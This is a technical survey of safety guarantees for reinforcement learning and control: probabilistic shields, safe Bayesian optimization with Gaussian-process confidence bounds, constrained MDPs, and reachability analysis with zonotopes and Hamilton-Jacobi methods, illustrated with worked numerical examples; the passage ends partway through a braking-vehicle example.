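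That result is relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, for every blocked action, some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far would make a violation possible whatever the agent did next. The real environment may be less dangerous. If the tank's inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it. Removing this restriction requires a better model, since the proof is already as tight as it can be.

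### Why tolerating some failures changes the problem

An absolute shield can be very restrictive when the environment is random, because it blocks actions with even a tiny chance of leading to failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, the agent fell in 12.5% of the time. This was already within a 20% cap, but an absolute shield blocked 98% of the agent's choices.

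A shield designed for the 20% cap should do better, but it can't always avoid blocking safe behaviour. Heck and colleagues prove that for any cap strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a five-state environment where every shield that enforces the cap also restricts some safe policy.

Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, and the probability of failure is capped at 50%. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one that always ends in failure. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms fails half the time, so it is safe. A policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. When the agent proposes the fatal action in room 1, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in room 2. A shield that never blocks a safe policy must therefore allow the action. The same argument applies in room 2, so the shield also allows the policy that always fails.

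The shield in this example has the exact value of every probability, so no bound on any policy's risk is loose. It still blocks safe policies because it evaluates a whole policy but observes only one of its possible runs. This doesn't matter under an absolute rule, because an action that is safe in room 1 stays safe whatever the agent would do in room 2.

### Fixed caps and tracked budgets

Even along a single run, a shield needs to keep track of what has happened. Suppose an agent's total probability of failure over two steps must not exceed 10%, and a shortcut carries a risk of 8%. A shield that splits this risk budget evenly, allowing 5% per step, always forbids the shortcut. A shield that tracks the remaining budget allows the shortcut once. If the next choice is between another such shortcut and a riskless road, it requires the road, because taking both shortcuts would bring the total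 risk to about 15%.

The caps don't have to be equal. *RECREG* (2026) proves that a shield can use any series of step caps that adds up to no more than the overall limit, provided the agent starts where a backup policy meets that limit. Caps of 8% and 2% would allow the shortcut at the first step but not at the second, while a tracked budget allows it at either.

Some shields assess each action separately, without keeping a budget. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A parameter δ sets how much extra risk is acceptable. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk.

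This can break the overall cap. In one of Heck and colleagues' examples, the agent has a 10% chance of failure even if it is as careful as possible. Taking either of two optional gambles raises that to 19%, and taking both raises it to 27.1%. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows both, because each on its own raises the risk only to 19%, so the agent can exceed a cap of 20%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may violate the safety rule with high probability. They also describe a stricter version that assumes the worst about all later choices. It guarantees that the agent stays within the cap, but it may be too restrictive or leave the agent with no permitted action.

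As a compromise, Heck and colleagues propose a shield that starts with only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds a choice, together with the history that led to it, if every policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the cap. In the coin-toss example, it would permit the fatal action in whichever room appeared first in the log, but not in the other. The table shows results under a 20% cap for two agents that had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety.

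| Shield | Corridor: choices allowed | Corridor: failure rate | Drone delivery: choices allowed | Drone delivery: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 24.0% |
| Absolute | 2.0% | 0% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Limit on the risk each action adds | 73.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 24.0% |
| Built from logs, ignoring history | 73.5% | 12.5% | 23.9% | 5.4% |
| Built from logs, using history | 96.8% | 12.5% | 65.6% | 20.0% |

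In the corridor, an ideal shield would allow everything, and the history-based shield comes close. The drone agent breaks the cap when unshielded, so some of the blocking is necessary, though the experiment can't show how much. Both log-built shields guarantee that the agent stays within the cap, which the limit on each action's added risk does not. Their extra permissiveness comes from data and computation. After 40,000 construction steps, the history-based shield was close to its most permissive in most tests. The order of the log matters because an unimportant choice added early can leave too little risk under the cap to allow a more valuable one later.

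### Letting the agent divide its own budget

A shield can avoid the coin-toss problem if the agent declares in advance how it will spend its budget. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield on this principle. It starts from β*(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching a failure that any policy can achieve from state s. Calculating β* exactly is slow for large models, so the shield uses an upper bound β that satisfies two conditions:

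- β(s) exceeds β*(s) by at most a chosen tolerance in every state.
- From every state that is not a failure, at least one action leads to next states whose average β is no higher than β(s).

A bound with the second property is called inductive, and it ensures that the agent always has a permitted action. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches β* from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. The researchers used interval iteration, a variant that also provides an upper bound.

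The shield then enlarges each state s to a pair (s, q), where q is the failure probability the agent may still incur. The agent starts with q equal to the overall cap p. At each step it chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns a budget q′(s′) to each possible next state s′. The shield requires

Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q and q′(s′) ≥ β(s′).

In words, the budgets must average no more than the current one, and each must be large enough for the agent to continue safely. (For a mixture, the average also runs over the actions.)

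In the two-step example, the agent starts with q = 10%. A failure state has β = 1, so it needs a budget of 100%, and the shortcut's 8% chance of failure uses 8 of the 10 percentage points. The other 2 points go to the 92% of cases in which the agent survives, which gives it a budget of 2/0.92, or about 2.2%. It can't take another 8% shortcut with certainty, but it may take one with a probability of about 27%, which brings the total risk to the full 10%.

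Under the safety theorem, every policy that chooses according to the current state and budget fails with probability at most p. This holds because the budget never rises on average and equals 100% whenever the agent fails. If p is 10%, for example, the budget starts at 10%, and failing in more than 10% of runs would push the average budget above that starting value.

By the optimality theorem, if β is exact, the best policy behind the shield earns as much as the best safe policy. The loss from looseness is again zero, this time with a tolerated failure rate. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign a budget of 100% to room 1 and 0% to room 2, or the reverse, so both safe policies remain available. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the agent's choices of action. Here the agent also commits to a budget split before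 the coin lands, so the shield can account for what would have happened in the other room.

If β is only an upper bound, the reward approaches the optimum as β approaches β*, provided that some policy fails with probability strictly below the cap. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't say how fast. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a formula for a related shield, under a technical condition on its simplified model. Let g be the largest gap between the bound and its exact value, and m the difference between the cap and the bound at the starting state. For every safe policy, the shield permits one that behaves identically except with probability at most

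g / (g + m).

Suppose the cap is 10% and the gap is 0.1 percentage points. If the bound at the start is 2%, the margin m is 8 points and the permitted policy differs in at most 1.2% of runs. If the bound at the start is 9.9%, the margin is 0.1 points and the limit rises to 50%. The same gap can therefore make the limit about 40 times higher when even the safest policy barely meets the cap.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man. The caps ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In two of the grid worlds, the agent had to get past lava with at most a 1% chance of falling in, although 4% of its moves went in a random wrong direction. The shielded agent stayed within the cap throughout training in every task. In the four grid worlds it also earned almost the maximum reward of 1, so the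 constraint, looseness and training together can have reduced its reward only slightly. The streaming task involves a tradeoff between safety and reward, and its optimum isn't known, so we can't tell from the result how much reward the agent lost to looseness.

Shielded PPO also earned significantly more reward than two methods that learn to respect a limit but offer no such guarantee. Both seemed to learn the limit, but neither maximised reward in every task. The researchers suggest that these methods converge slowly when the safety limit is very restrictive. If so, their lower reward comes from training, and the comparison is weak evidence of how tight the shield is.

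### When the shield has to learn the risks

The theorems above assume that the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces these probabilities with a critic, a neural network that learns from experience to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. The cost might be 1 for each step in which a robot exceeds a speed limit, multiplied by another factor of γ for each step that has passed. ProSh limits the average total cost over many runs, so the total for a single run may be far above the limit.

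Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. If the agent starts with a budget x₀, and the critic estimates that this budget is achievable, the expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

(A summary in the paper gives half this error term, but the proof supports the full one.)

The error also affects how large the budget needs to be. If the true limit is d, a critic that overestimates costs may block the best safe policy. In deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible outcome, a starting budget of d + 2Δ is enough to keep that policy available. The guaranteed cost then becomes

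d + 2Δ + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

The experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the last term 400Δ. With a limit of 10, as in most of the tasks, the formulas give these values:

| Critic's largest error Δ | Budget that keeps the best safe policy | Guaranteed cost with that budget | Budget needed to guarantee a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.002 | 10.402 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.02 | 14.02 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 10.05 | 20.05 | 0 |
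| 0.1 | 10.2 | 50.2 | none |

A designer with an error of 0.01 can keep the best policy and accept a guarantee of about 14, or insist on 10 and start the agent with a budget of 6. The second choice may rule out policies whose true total cost is between 6 and 10, only because the bound is loose. At an error of 0.025, insisting on 10 leaves no budget. If each step adds at most 1 to the cost, the total can range from 0 to 200. To leave the agent any budget, the critic's error must therefore stay below 1/8,000 of that range in every state and for every action, which is hard to check for a neural network.

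Even with a perfect critic, ProSh can lose reward in random environments. It lets the agent choose a budget for each action, but a fixed formula then divides that budget among the possible next states. In the coin-toss example, each room would receive a 50% budget. Suppose the fatal action earns 10 in room 1 and nothing in room 2. The best safe policy always takes it in room 1 and earns 5 on average. Under ProSh's formula, the agent could take it only half the time in room 1 and would earn 2.5. The optimality theorem therefore covers only deterministic environments, and the researchers suggest learning which next states should get more of the budget.

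In tests on six simulated robot tasks, ProSh stayed under the cost limit throughout training in two and after a few steps in two more. In the other two, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, it occasionally went slightly over the limit and earned less reward than some methods that broke the limit more often. The only method that was always safe in those two tasks earned almost no reward. The experiments didn't measure Δ, so they can't show how close the actual costs came to the guaranteed ones.

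### Models, observations and numbers of states

All the exact results depend on a correct safety model. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins automatically if the environment does something the model ruled out, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds after that. Wrong probabilities are also dangerous. If the shortcut's real risk is 12% and the model's estimate is 8%, a budget-tracking shield will allow it and the agent will exceed its 10% cap in one move. Jansen and colleagues note that such errors accumulate over time, which is one reason their shield estimates risk over only the next ten steps. Designers who learn the model from samples need extra margins for error.

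The shield also needs the current state as an input. The tank's shield can't apply its 93-litre limit without an accurate reading of the water level. Delayed or partial observations require different shields.

Finally, the number of states has to be manageable. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the work of building and solving a safety game grows linearly with the number of states, but every additional moving object multiplies that number. One of Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man mazes has about 10^50 states. The dots that Pac-Man eats don't affect whether a ghost catches him, so they can be left out, which reduces the number to about 10^12. That was still too many to analyse at once, so the researchers split the problem into pieces of about a million states, and the largest maze took around six hours. A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so its designers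 have to group infinitely many states into a finite number of cells. To remain sound, the shield must treat a whole cell as unsafe if any state in it might be.

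## Theorems on confidence bounds and safe exploration

A shield needs a model of the dangers before the agent starts. Without one, a system has to learn what is safe by trying things, yet it may try only what it can already prove safe. Engineers face this problem when they tune a drone's flight controller. A better setting probably exists, but a bad one could crash the drone, and they can only find out how a setting performs by flying with it. The system starts from a setting known to be safe and uses the results to predict how others would behave. Which of those it can try next depends on how much uncertainty it attaches to its predictions.

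### Predicting settings nobody has tried

The usual prediction method is Gaussian process regression. From measurements at some settings, it computes a best estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for every other setting a. The designer supplies a kernel k(a, a′), a function that specifies how strongly the results at two settings should be related. For n measurements y, the formulas are

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y and σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹k(a).

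Here K contains the kernel values between the measured settings, k(a) contains those between a and each measured setting, and λ² is the assumed noise variance.

Suppose k(a, a) = 1 for every setting a, and the system has measured one setting so often that the noise has averaged out. The safety value there is 1.05, and any value below 0 would mean a crash. A neighbouring setting has a correlation ρ of 0.954 with the first. Its estimated safety value is ρ × 1.05, or about 1, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), or about 0.3. More measurements at the first setting can't reduce that standard deviation.

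To decide whether the neighbour is safe, the system subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the estimate. A multiplier of 2 gives a lower limit of 0.4, so the system may try the neighbour, but a multiplier of 4 gives −0.2, so it may not. The largest multiplier that still allows the neighbour is about 3.3.

If all the other settings are less correlated with the first than the neighbour is, they have lower estimates and larger standard deviations, so with a multiplier of 4 the system rejects them too. It then stays at the first setting, however many more flights the engineers allow. With a multiplier of 2, the system tries the neighbour, learns its value and can use that value to assess settings further away.

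### SafeOpt step by step

Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm for this problem, SafeOpt, in 2015. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to cases where safety and performance are separate quantities. Let f be the performance to maximise and g a safety measure that must not fall below 0, such as the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle. The algorithm works on a finite list of settings:

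1. Start with a set of settings already known to be safe.
2. Compute lower and upper confidence limits for f and g at every setting, and keep the tightest limits found so far.
3. Enlarge the safe set. The designer assumes that g changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings, so a new setting qualifies if the lower limit on g at some safe setting, minus L times the distance, is at least 0.
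4. List the candidate maximizers, the safe settings whose upper limit on f is at least as high as the best lower limit on f.
5. List the candidate expanders, the safe settings that would add a new setting to the safe set if g turned out to equal its upper limit.
6. Try the candidate with the widest confidence interval, then return to step 2.

The published loop runs indefinitely, but the proof suggests stopping once the safe set no longer grows and every candidate's interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. A practical version drops L and treats as safe any setting whose own lower limit is at least 0, as in the example above.

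### The best reachable setting

SafeOpt's theorem compares the result with what a learner could achieve if it knew g to within ε at every setting in its safe set. Such a learner could add every setting a′ for which some safe setting a satisfies

g(a) − ε − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0,

then repeat from the enlarged set until nothing more qualified. The final set is the reachable safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and, after a finite number of trials, its recommended setting performs within ε of the best one in the reachable set.

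The best safe setting may lie outside that set. If a band of dangerous settings separates two safe regions, SafeOpt stays in the region where it started.

A loose value of L can also shrink the reachable set. Suppose g is 0.5 at the edge of the safe set, ε is 0.1 and the settings are 0.1 apart. The safe set can grow by 0.2 with L = 2, which adds two settings, but by only 0.08 with L = 5, which adds none. If g never changes by more than 2 per unit, both values are valid, but the looser one ends the search. The result is still near-optimal under the theorem, because the theorem uses the same L to define the reachable set.

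In this version a loose multiplier costs time instead, since repeated trials eventually narrow the intervals at safe settings. The theorem's number of trials n must satisfy

n / (βγ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

where β is the square of the multiplier, N is the number of settings reachable with perfect knowledge, and C depends on the noise. The information gain γ measures the most that the trials could reveal about the unknown functions. With a noise level of 0.1, 100 reachable settings, ε = 0.1, a multiplier of 4 and γ = 10, the formula requires about 2.8 million trials. Doubling the multiplier quadruples that number. The formula is itself an upper bound, so a real search may finish much sooner.

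### What goes into the multiplier

A rigorous multiplier has to make the confidence limits hold at every setting and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, give the standard one as

B + (R/λ)√(γ + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R describes the size of the noise. Large noise values must be at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve. The information gain γ is the largest value of ln det(I + K/λ²) over all choices of n settings. (Berkenkamp and colleagues define γ as half of this and use different constants in the multiplier.) γ grows slowly for kernels that describe smooth functions and faster for those that allow rough ones.

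B is an assumed limit on the complexity of the unknown function, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains the functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred on different settings. For a function Σαⱼk(·, xⱼ), the squared norm is ΣΣαᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Tall or abruptly changing functions have large norms. Setting B too low can lead to unsafe trials, while setting it too high can make the search overcautious or stop it early (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*).

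In the drone example, suppose B = 2, R = λ and δ = 5%. Even with γ set to 0, the multiplier is 2 + 2.45 = 4.45, which puts the neighbour's lower limit at −0.33. The smallest B that allows a measured value of 1.05 is 1.05, which still gives a multiplier of 3.5, above the cutoff. This formula therefore never justified the multiplier of 2. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) points out that implementations usually use 2 or some other constant and so lose the guarantee.

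Yet the neighbour is provably safe under the same assumptions. Explaining the measured value of 1.05 uses up 1.05² of the squared norm of 2², which leaves at most √(4 − 1.1) = 1.70 for everything else. The neighbour's value is therefore at least 1 − 1.70 × 0.3 = 0.49. The standard formula gives a looser bound because it uses the full norm without subtracting the part that explains the measurement, and still adds a margin for noise that has already averaged out. A system that judges safety by this formula alone never leaves its first setting, and the entire loss comes from the looseness of the bound.

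### Tighter inequalities for kernel regression

*Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (Flynn and Reeb, 2024) removes this kind of slack. Its method keeps two separate conditions on the unknown function: its norm is at most B, and its values lie within a computed distance of the measurements. The lower limit at a setting is the smallest value that any function meeting both conditions can take there. In the drone example, this limit approaches 0.49 as measurements accumulate at the first setting, and the system can move on.

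Older methods merge the two conditions into one, which admits extra functions. Flynn and Reeb can also merge them for faster computation, and their upper limit is still strictly lower than those of two widely used earlier methods at every confidence level, under the same assumptions about the norm and the noise. The exact problem becomes slow to solve as data accumulate, but an equivalent form requires a search over only one number.

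Some of the earlier progress removed a different source of looseness. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the original 2010 bound "quite loose" and notes that the 2010 analysis covered only bounded noise. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017) replaced an explicit dependence on the number of features, which is infinite for many kernels, with a dependence on the information gain. These later bounds are tighter under a weaker assumption, since they also allow unbounded noise.

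How much two further refinements help depends on the problem. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) matches the regularization λ² to the smoothness of the kernel, and Flynn and Reeb credit this with tightening the limits for certain kernels. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) replaces a fixed limit on the total variance with one that can be updated as data arrive. This should help most when the noise is usually much smaller than its worst case, but it requires a valid bound on the variance at each step.

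### A limit on further tightening

The information gain enters the multiplier because the system chooses each trial after seeing earlier results. If engineers fix all the trials in advance, the multiplier needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of trials, under suitable conditions on the kernel. Hu and Simchi-Levi answered an open question by proving that logarithmic growth is not always enough when the choices depend on earlier results.

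The example has two inputs. The true function is a straight line in the first input, but the kernel also allows waves in the second. The second input follows a fixed schedule. The first is chosen based on the noise in earlier measurements, so that the errors push the estimated slope in one direction. With probability at least 6/11, the error at a test point fixed beforehand is then at least a constant fraction of B + (R/λ)√γ standard deviations. For one version of the kernel, taking 16 times as many measurements roughly doubles the multiplier needed for a valid interval.

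This rules out a much slower-growing multiplier that works for every kernel and every way of choosing trials. It is still unknown whether the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, which are common in practice, need the same growth. An analysis specific to SafeOpt might justify a smaller multiplier, because SafeOpt chooses trials to reduce uncertainty, whereas the trials in the example were chosen to mislead. The theorem also leaves room for better constants, which can matter a great deal. In the drone example, the difference between 4.45 and 1.70 determined whether the search could begin.

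### Inflated costs in constrained decision processes

When an action affects what happens next, the system has to evaluate whole policies. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, as with ProSh. The learner starts without the transition probabilities but has one baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin m.

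Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proposed an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It adds a penalty for uncertainty to the estimated cost of each action,

(1 + HS)√(Z/n),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, n is how often the learner has taken that action in that state at that step, and Z is a logarithmic term. The factor HS allows for errors in the probability of each possible next state, any of which could affect the cost of up to H steps. OptPess-LP runs the baseline until the baseline's own inflated cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. After that, it considers every policy whose inflated cost is within the limit and chooses the one with the highest reward estimate, including a bonus for rarely tried actions. With high probability, the expected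 cost is within the limit in every episode.

The penalty can be extremely loose. With 10 steps, 20 states, two actions, a million episodes and 99% confidence, it is about 1,104/√n for an action taken n times. Even an action taken in all million episodes has a penalty of 1.10, although no step has an expected cost above 1. OptPess-LP would therefore run the baseline for all million episodes, whatever the margin.

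*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reduces the penalty by using the estimated variance of each transition, so next states that almost always or almost never occur add little to it. If every action in the same example leads to one of two equally likely states, the penalty after a million visits is about 0.13. DOPE also plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that still fit the data, which encourages exploration, while the inflated costs keep the chosen policy safe. Its guarantee and required baseline match those of OptPess-LP, but its proven limit on lost reward is lower by a factor of √S.

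*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tightened the penalty again under the same assumptions. DOPE allows for the largest possible future cost at every step, but the uncertainty about future costs can't be that large at all steps of an episode at once. Using this lowers the limit on lost reward by a further factor of √H. But the main coefficient in the penalty changes from 2H to 8√H, so it is smaller only for episodes longer than 16 steps. At 100 steps it falls from 200 to 80, though the new penalty also has extra terms that are large until the learner has a lot of data.

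*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to problems with linear function approximation, which describes states by features instead of listing them separately. Its algorithm runs the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

### The price of a small margin

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always using the best safe policy. For OptPess-LP, DOPE and the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, the main term in the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes and is proportional to 1/m, where m is the margin. Reducing the margin from 1 to 0.1 makes this term 10 times larger. The bound on the length of DOPE's initial baseline-only phase is proportional to 1/m², so it becomes 100 times larger. Because the penalties shrink like 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, fitting them into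 a margin one tenth as large takes 100 times as much data.

A different algorithm, S-OPS, explores from the start by choosing at random between the baseline and a new policy. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe its rule, which gives the new policy the highest probability that keeps the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the upper bound on the new policy's cost is 14:

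| Baseline's expected cost | Margin | Probability of running the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 56% |
| 9 | 1 | 20% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.4% |

The new policy's true cost may be only 9, in which case the learner could safely run it every time. Tightening the upper bound from 14 to 12 would let the learner run it 33% of the time instead of 20%.

A small initial margin doesn't have to slow the learner permanently. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm first looks for a policy with a larger margin, using the original baseline to stay safe, and then makes that policy the new baseline. If d is the initial margin, ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve and T is the number of episodes, the regret is at most of order

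√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

compared with √T/d for S-OPS. With d = 0.1, ρ = 1 and a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,010. The safety guarantee is unchanged. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, d and ρ in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. Beyond that point, a learner facing the worst case needs a better baseline or more prior knowledge of the environment, because a tighter proof can't reduce the order of the loss.

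## How reachability calculations overestimate danger

Engineers who have equations for a vehicle's motion can calculate its safe states instead of discovering them by trial, as a safe exploration algorithm does. The calculation uses the equations and a disturbance bound, which is the assumed limit on wind and other unknowns. It can run forward from where the vehicle starts or backward from the failures.

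### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time, for any allowed starting state and any disturbance within the bound. The sets for a whole period together form a tube. If the tube contains no failure state, the system is safe for that period. For many types of systems, no algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, 2021), so engineers usually compute a larger set that encloses the true one. If a drone's true tube passes 20 cm from a wall but the computed tube is 30 cm too wide on that side, the proof fails and the drone has to take another route.

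A backward reachable set contains the states from which the disturbance can force a failure, whatever the controller does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The backward set includes states in which the aircraft are more than five miles apart, but one pilot can no longer keep that distance if the other does the worst possible thing. The safe set contains all the states outside the backward tube, so overestimating the tube shrinks the safe set and makes the controller intervene earlier than necessary.

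### The wrapping effect

The simplest enclosure for a forward set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose a system has two state variables and each step rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin. The starting states form a square with corners at (±1, ±1). After one step, the square's corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2 from the origin, so the enclosing box is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates this larger box, and the box that encloses the result is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide.

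This is the wrapping effect, which Nickel (1983), in *Using Interval Methods for the Numerical Solution of ODE's*, credits R. E. Moore with noticing first. Shorter steps usually make a simulation more accurate, but here they make the bound worse:

| Rotation per step | Steps in a full turn | Growth of the box in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 8 | 16 times |
| 30° | 12 | 42 times |
| 10° | 36 | about 200 times |
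| 1° | 360 | about 480 times |

As the steps shrink towards zero, the growth approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

Kühn points out that enclosures can grow exponentially even when the system itself is stable. If each 45-degree step also shrinks the state by 10%, the true square is 57% narrower after a full turn, while the box is almost seven times as wide as at the start. A disc would enclose a rotating set without any growth, but Nickel warns that for other systems discs and spheres are even more likely than boxes to grow explosively.

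### Zonotopes

A better shape is one that can turn with the system. A zonotope is the set of points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₚgₚ, with every α between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g are its generators. The square above has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate a zonotope, a program rotates the centre and each generator, and the result is exact. After eight steps it has the original square again.

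Disturbances make this calculation take more time and memory, because each step adds generators for the new pushes that could have occurred. The square starts with two generators, so if each step adds two more, it has 2,002 after 1,000 steps. According to Althoff and colleagues, the total time and memory grow quadratically with the number of steps.

Programs usually limit the computation by replacing many generators with a few, and this brings back some wrapping. For example, the single generator (1, 1) gives a diagonal line segment, but the box that encloses it is a square, which includes the corner (1, −1), far from the segment. When a program simplifies the set at every step, engineers generally can't make the error as small as they want by shortening the time steps.

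How much a set is overestimated depends partly on how it is simplified. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, compare two ways of removing a surplus generator: putting a box around it, or stretching other generators to cover it. Their method estimates which will enlarge the set less after the system's next movement. The simplified set always encloses the original, so the guarantee still holds. On 11 nonlinear test scenarios, the method gave tighter sets than the best of four standard methods in almost all cases and took about 10% longer on average. Some runs with the standard methods failed completely because the sets grew too large. The new method did worse on two groups of scenarios, apparently because it predicted the next movement badly.

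Linear systems with fixed dynamics don't need this compromise, because a disturbance has the same effect whatever state the system is in. A program can therefore move the starting set and the latest disturbance set forward separately, and add each disturbance set to a running total that it never has to transform. Althoff and colleagues explain that this method adds no looseness and that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

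An older method for linear systems follows the corners of the starting set. In 10 dimensions, a box has 1,024 corners to follow, while a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle, has 11. Nickel reports that J. Conradt used this method on the rotating system and still had error bounds below 0.005 after more than 340 turns.

### Taylor models and splitting

Zonotopes are convex, but nonlinear systems often have curved reachable sets. Suppose a system's possible states are (x, x²) with x between −1 and 1. Any convex set that contains both ends of this curve also contains (0, 1), although the system's only possible state at x = 0 is (0, 0). If there were an obstacle at (0, 1), no safety check based on a convex enclosure could show that the system avoids it.

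A Taylor model avoids this by storing a polynomial and a small interval. The polynomial gives the approximate state at each time as a function of the starting state, and the interval covers the polynomial's error. To find a valid interval, a program commonly guesses one, uses the equations of motion to check whether it is large enough, and enlarges it if it isn't.

The drawback is the number of terms, since a general polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables has 30,045,015 of them. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) reduces this number with a representation that can describe the same sets but stores only the terms in use. One of its examples needs a single term instead of the older form's 30 million. Curved sets are still hard to compare with obstacles, so programs often break them into zonotopes first. In one example in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with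 Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024), just plotting the set for one moment this way took around two hours.

Splitting also helps with plain boxes. If a program cuts the rotating square into 10 × 10 small squares, each small box still grows 16 times in a turn, but it starts at a tenth of the width, so together the boxes cover a region 2.5 times as wide as the true square. With 100 × 100 pieces, the region is only 1.15 times as wide, though after a second turn it is about 3.6 times as wide. In six dimensions, 10 pieces per side make a million pieces in total, and 100 per side make a trillion. To avoid handling all the pieces from the beginning, a program can wait to split the set until it has become too large, as *C1 Lohner Algorithm* describes.

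Engineers can check whether tightening the outer enclosure further is worthwhile by computing an inner approximation, which contains only states the system can really reach. According to *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024), an inner approximation can prove that a system breaks a safety rule. No tighter enclosure will help if the inner set includes a failure, but if only the outer set does, the enclosure may be too loose.

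### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The usual method for backward sets is a continuous-time version of the game that a shield's designer solves, with the disturbance as the controller's opponent. Time t is negative and runs up to 0, the end of the period. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the game is

∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_b ∇V · f(x, a, b) = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

The terms have the following meanings:

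- x is the state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and f(x, a, b) is its rate of change under control a and disturbance b.
- g(x) measures the distance from failure. It is positive outside the failure states and zero or negative inside them.
- V(t, x) is the value g will have at time 0 if the system is in state x at time t and both players make their best moves.
- ∇V shows how V varies with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the system's motion changes V.
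- maxₐ means that the controller picks the action that is best for V, and min_b means that the disturbance then picks the worst response.
- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes at a fixed state as time passes. It cancels the effect of the motion, so V stays constant along the path that results from best play.

The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward set, which in this version covers only failures at time 0. To include earlier failures, programs replace the max-min term with zero whenever it is positive. V can then only fall as the calculation moves back in time, so a state marked as dangerous stays marked.

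### A braking vehicle

Suppose a vehicle is d metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s², and engineers assume that a disturbance, such as a tailwind or a slope, can speed it up by at most 3 m/s². Less distance and more speed both increase the danger, so the safest control is full braking and the worst disturbance is a constant push of 3 m/s². In that case, the vehicle slows at 2 m/s² and needs v²/4 metres to stop.

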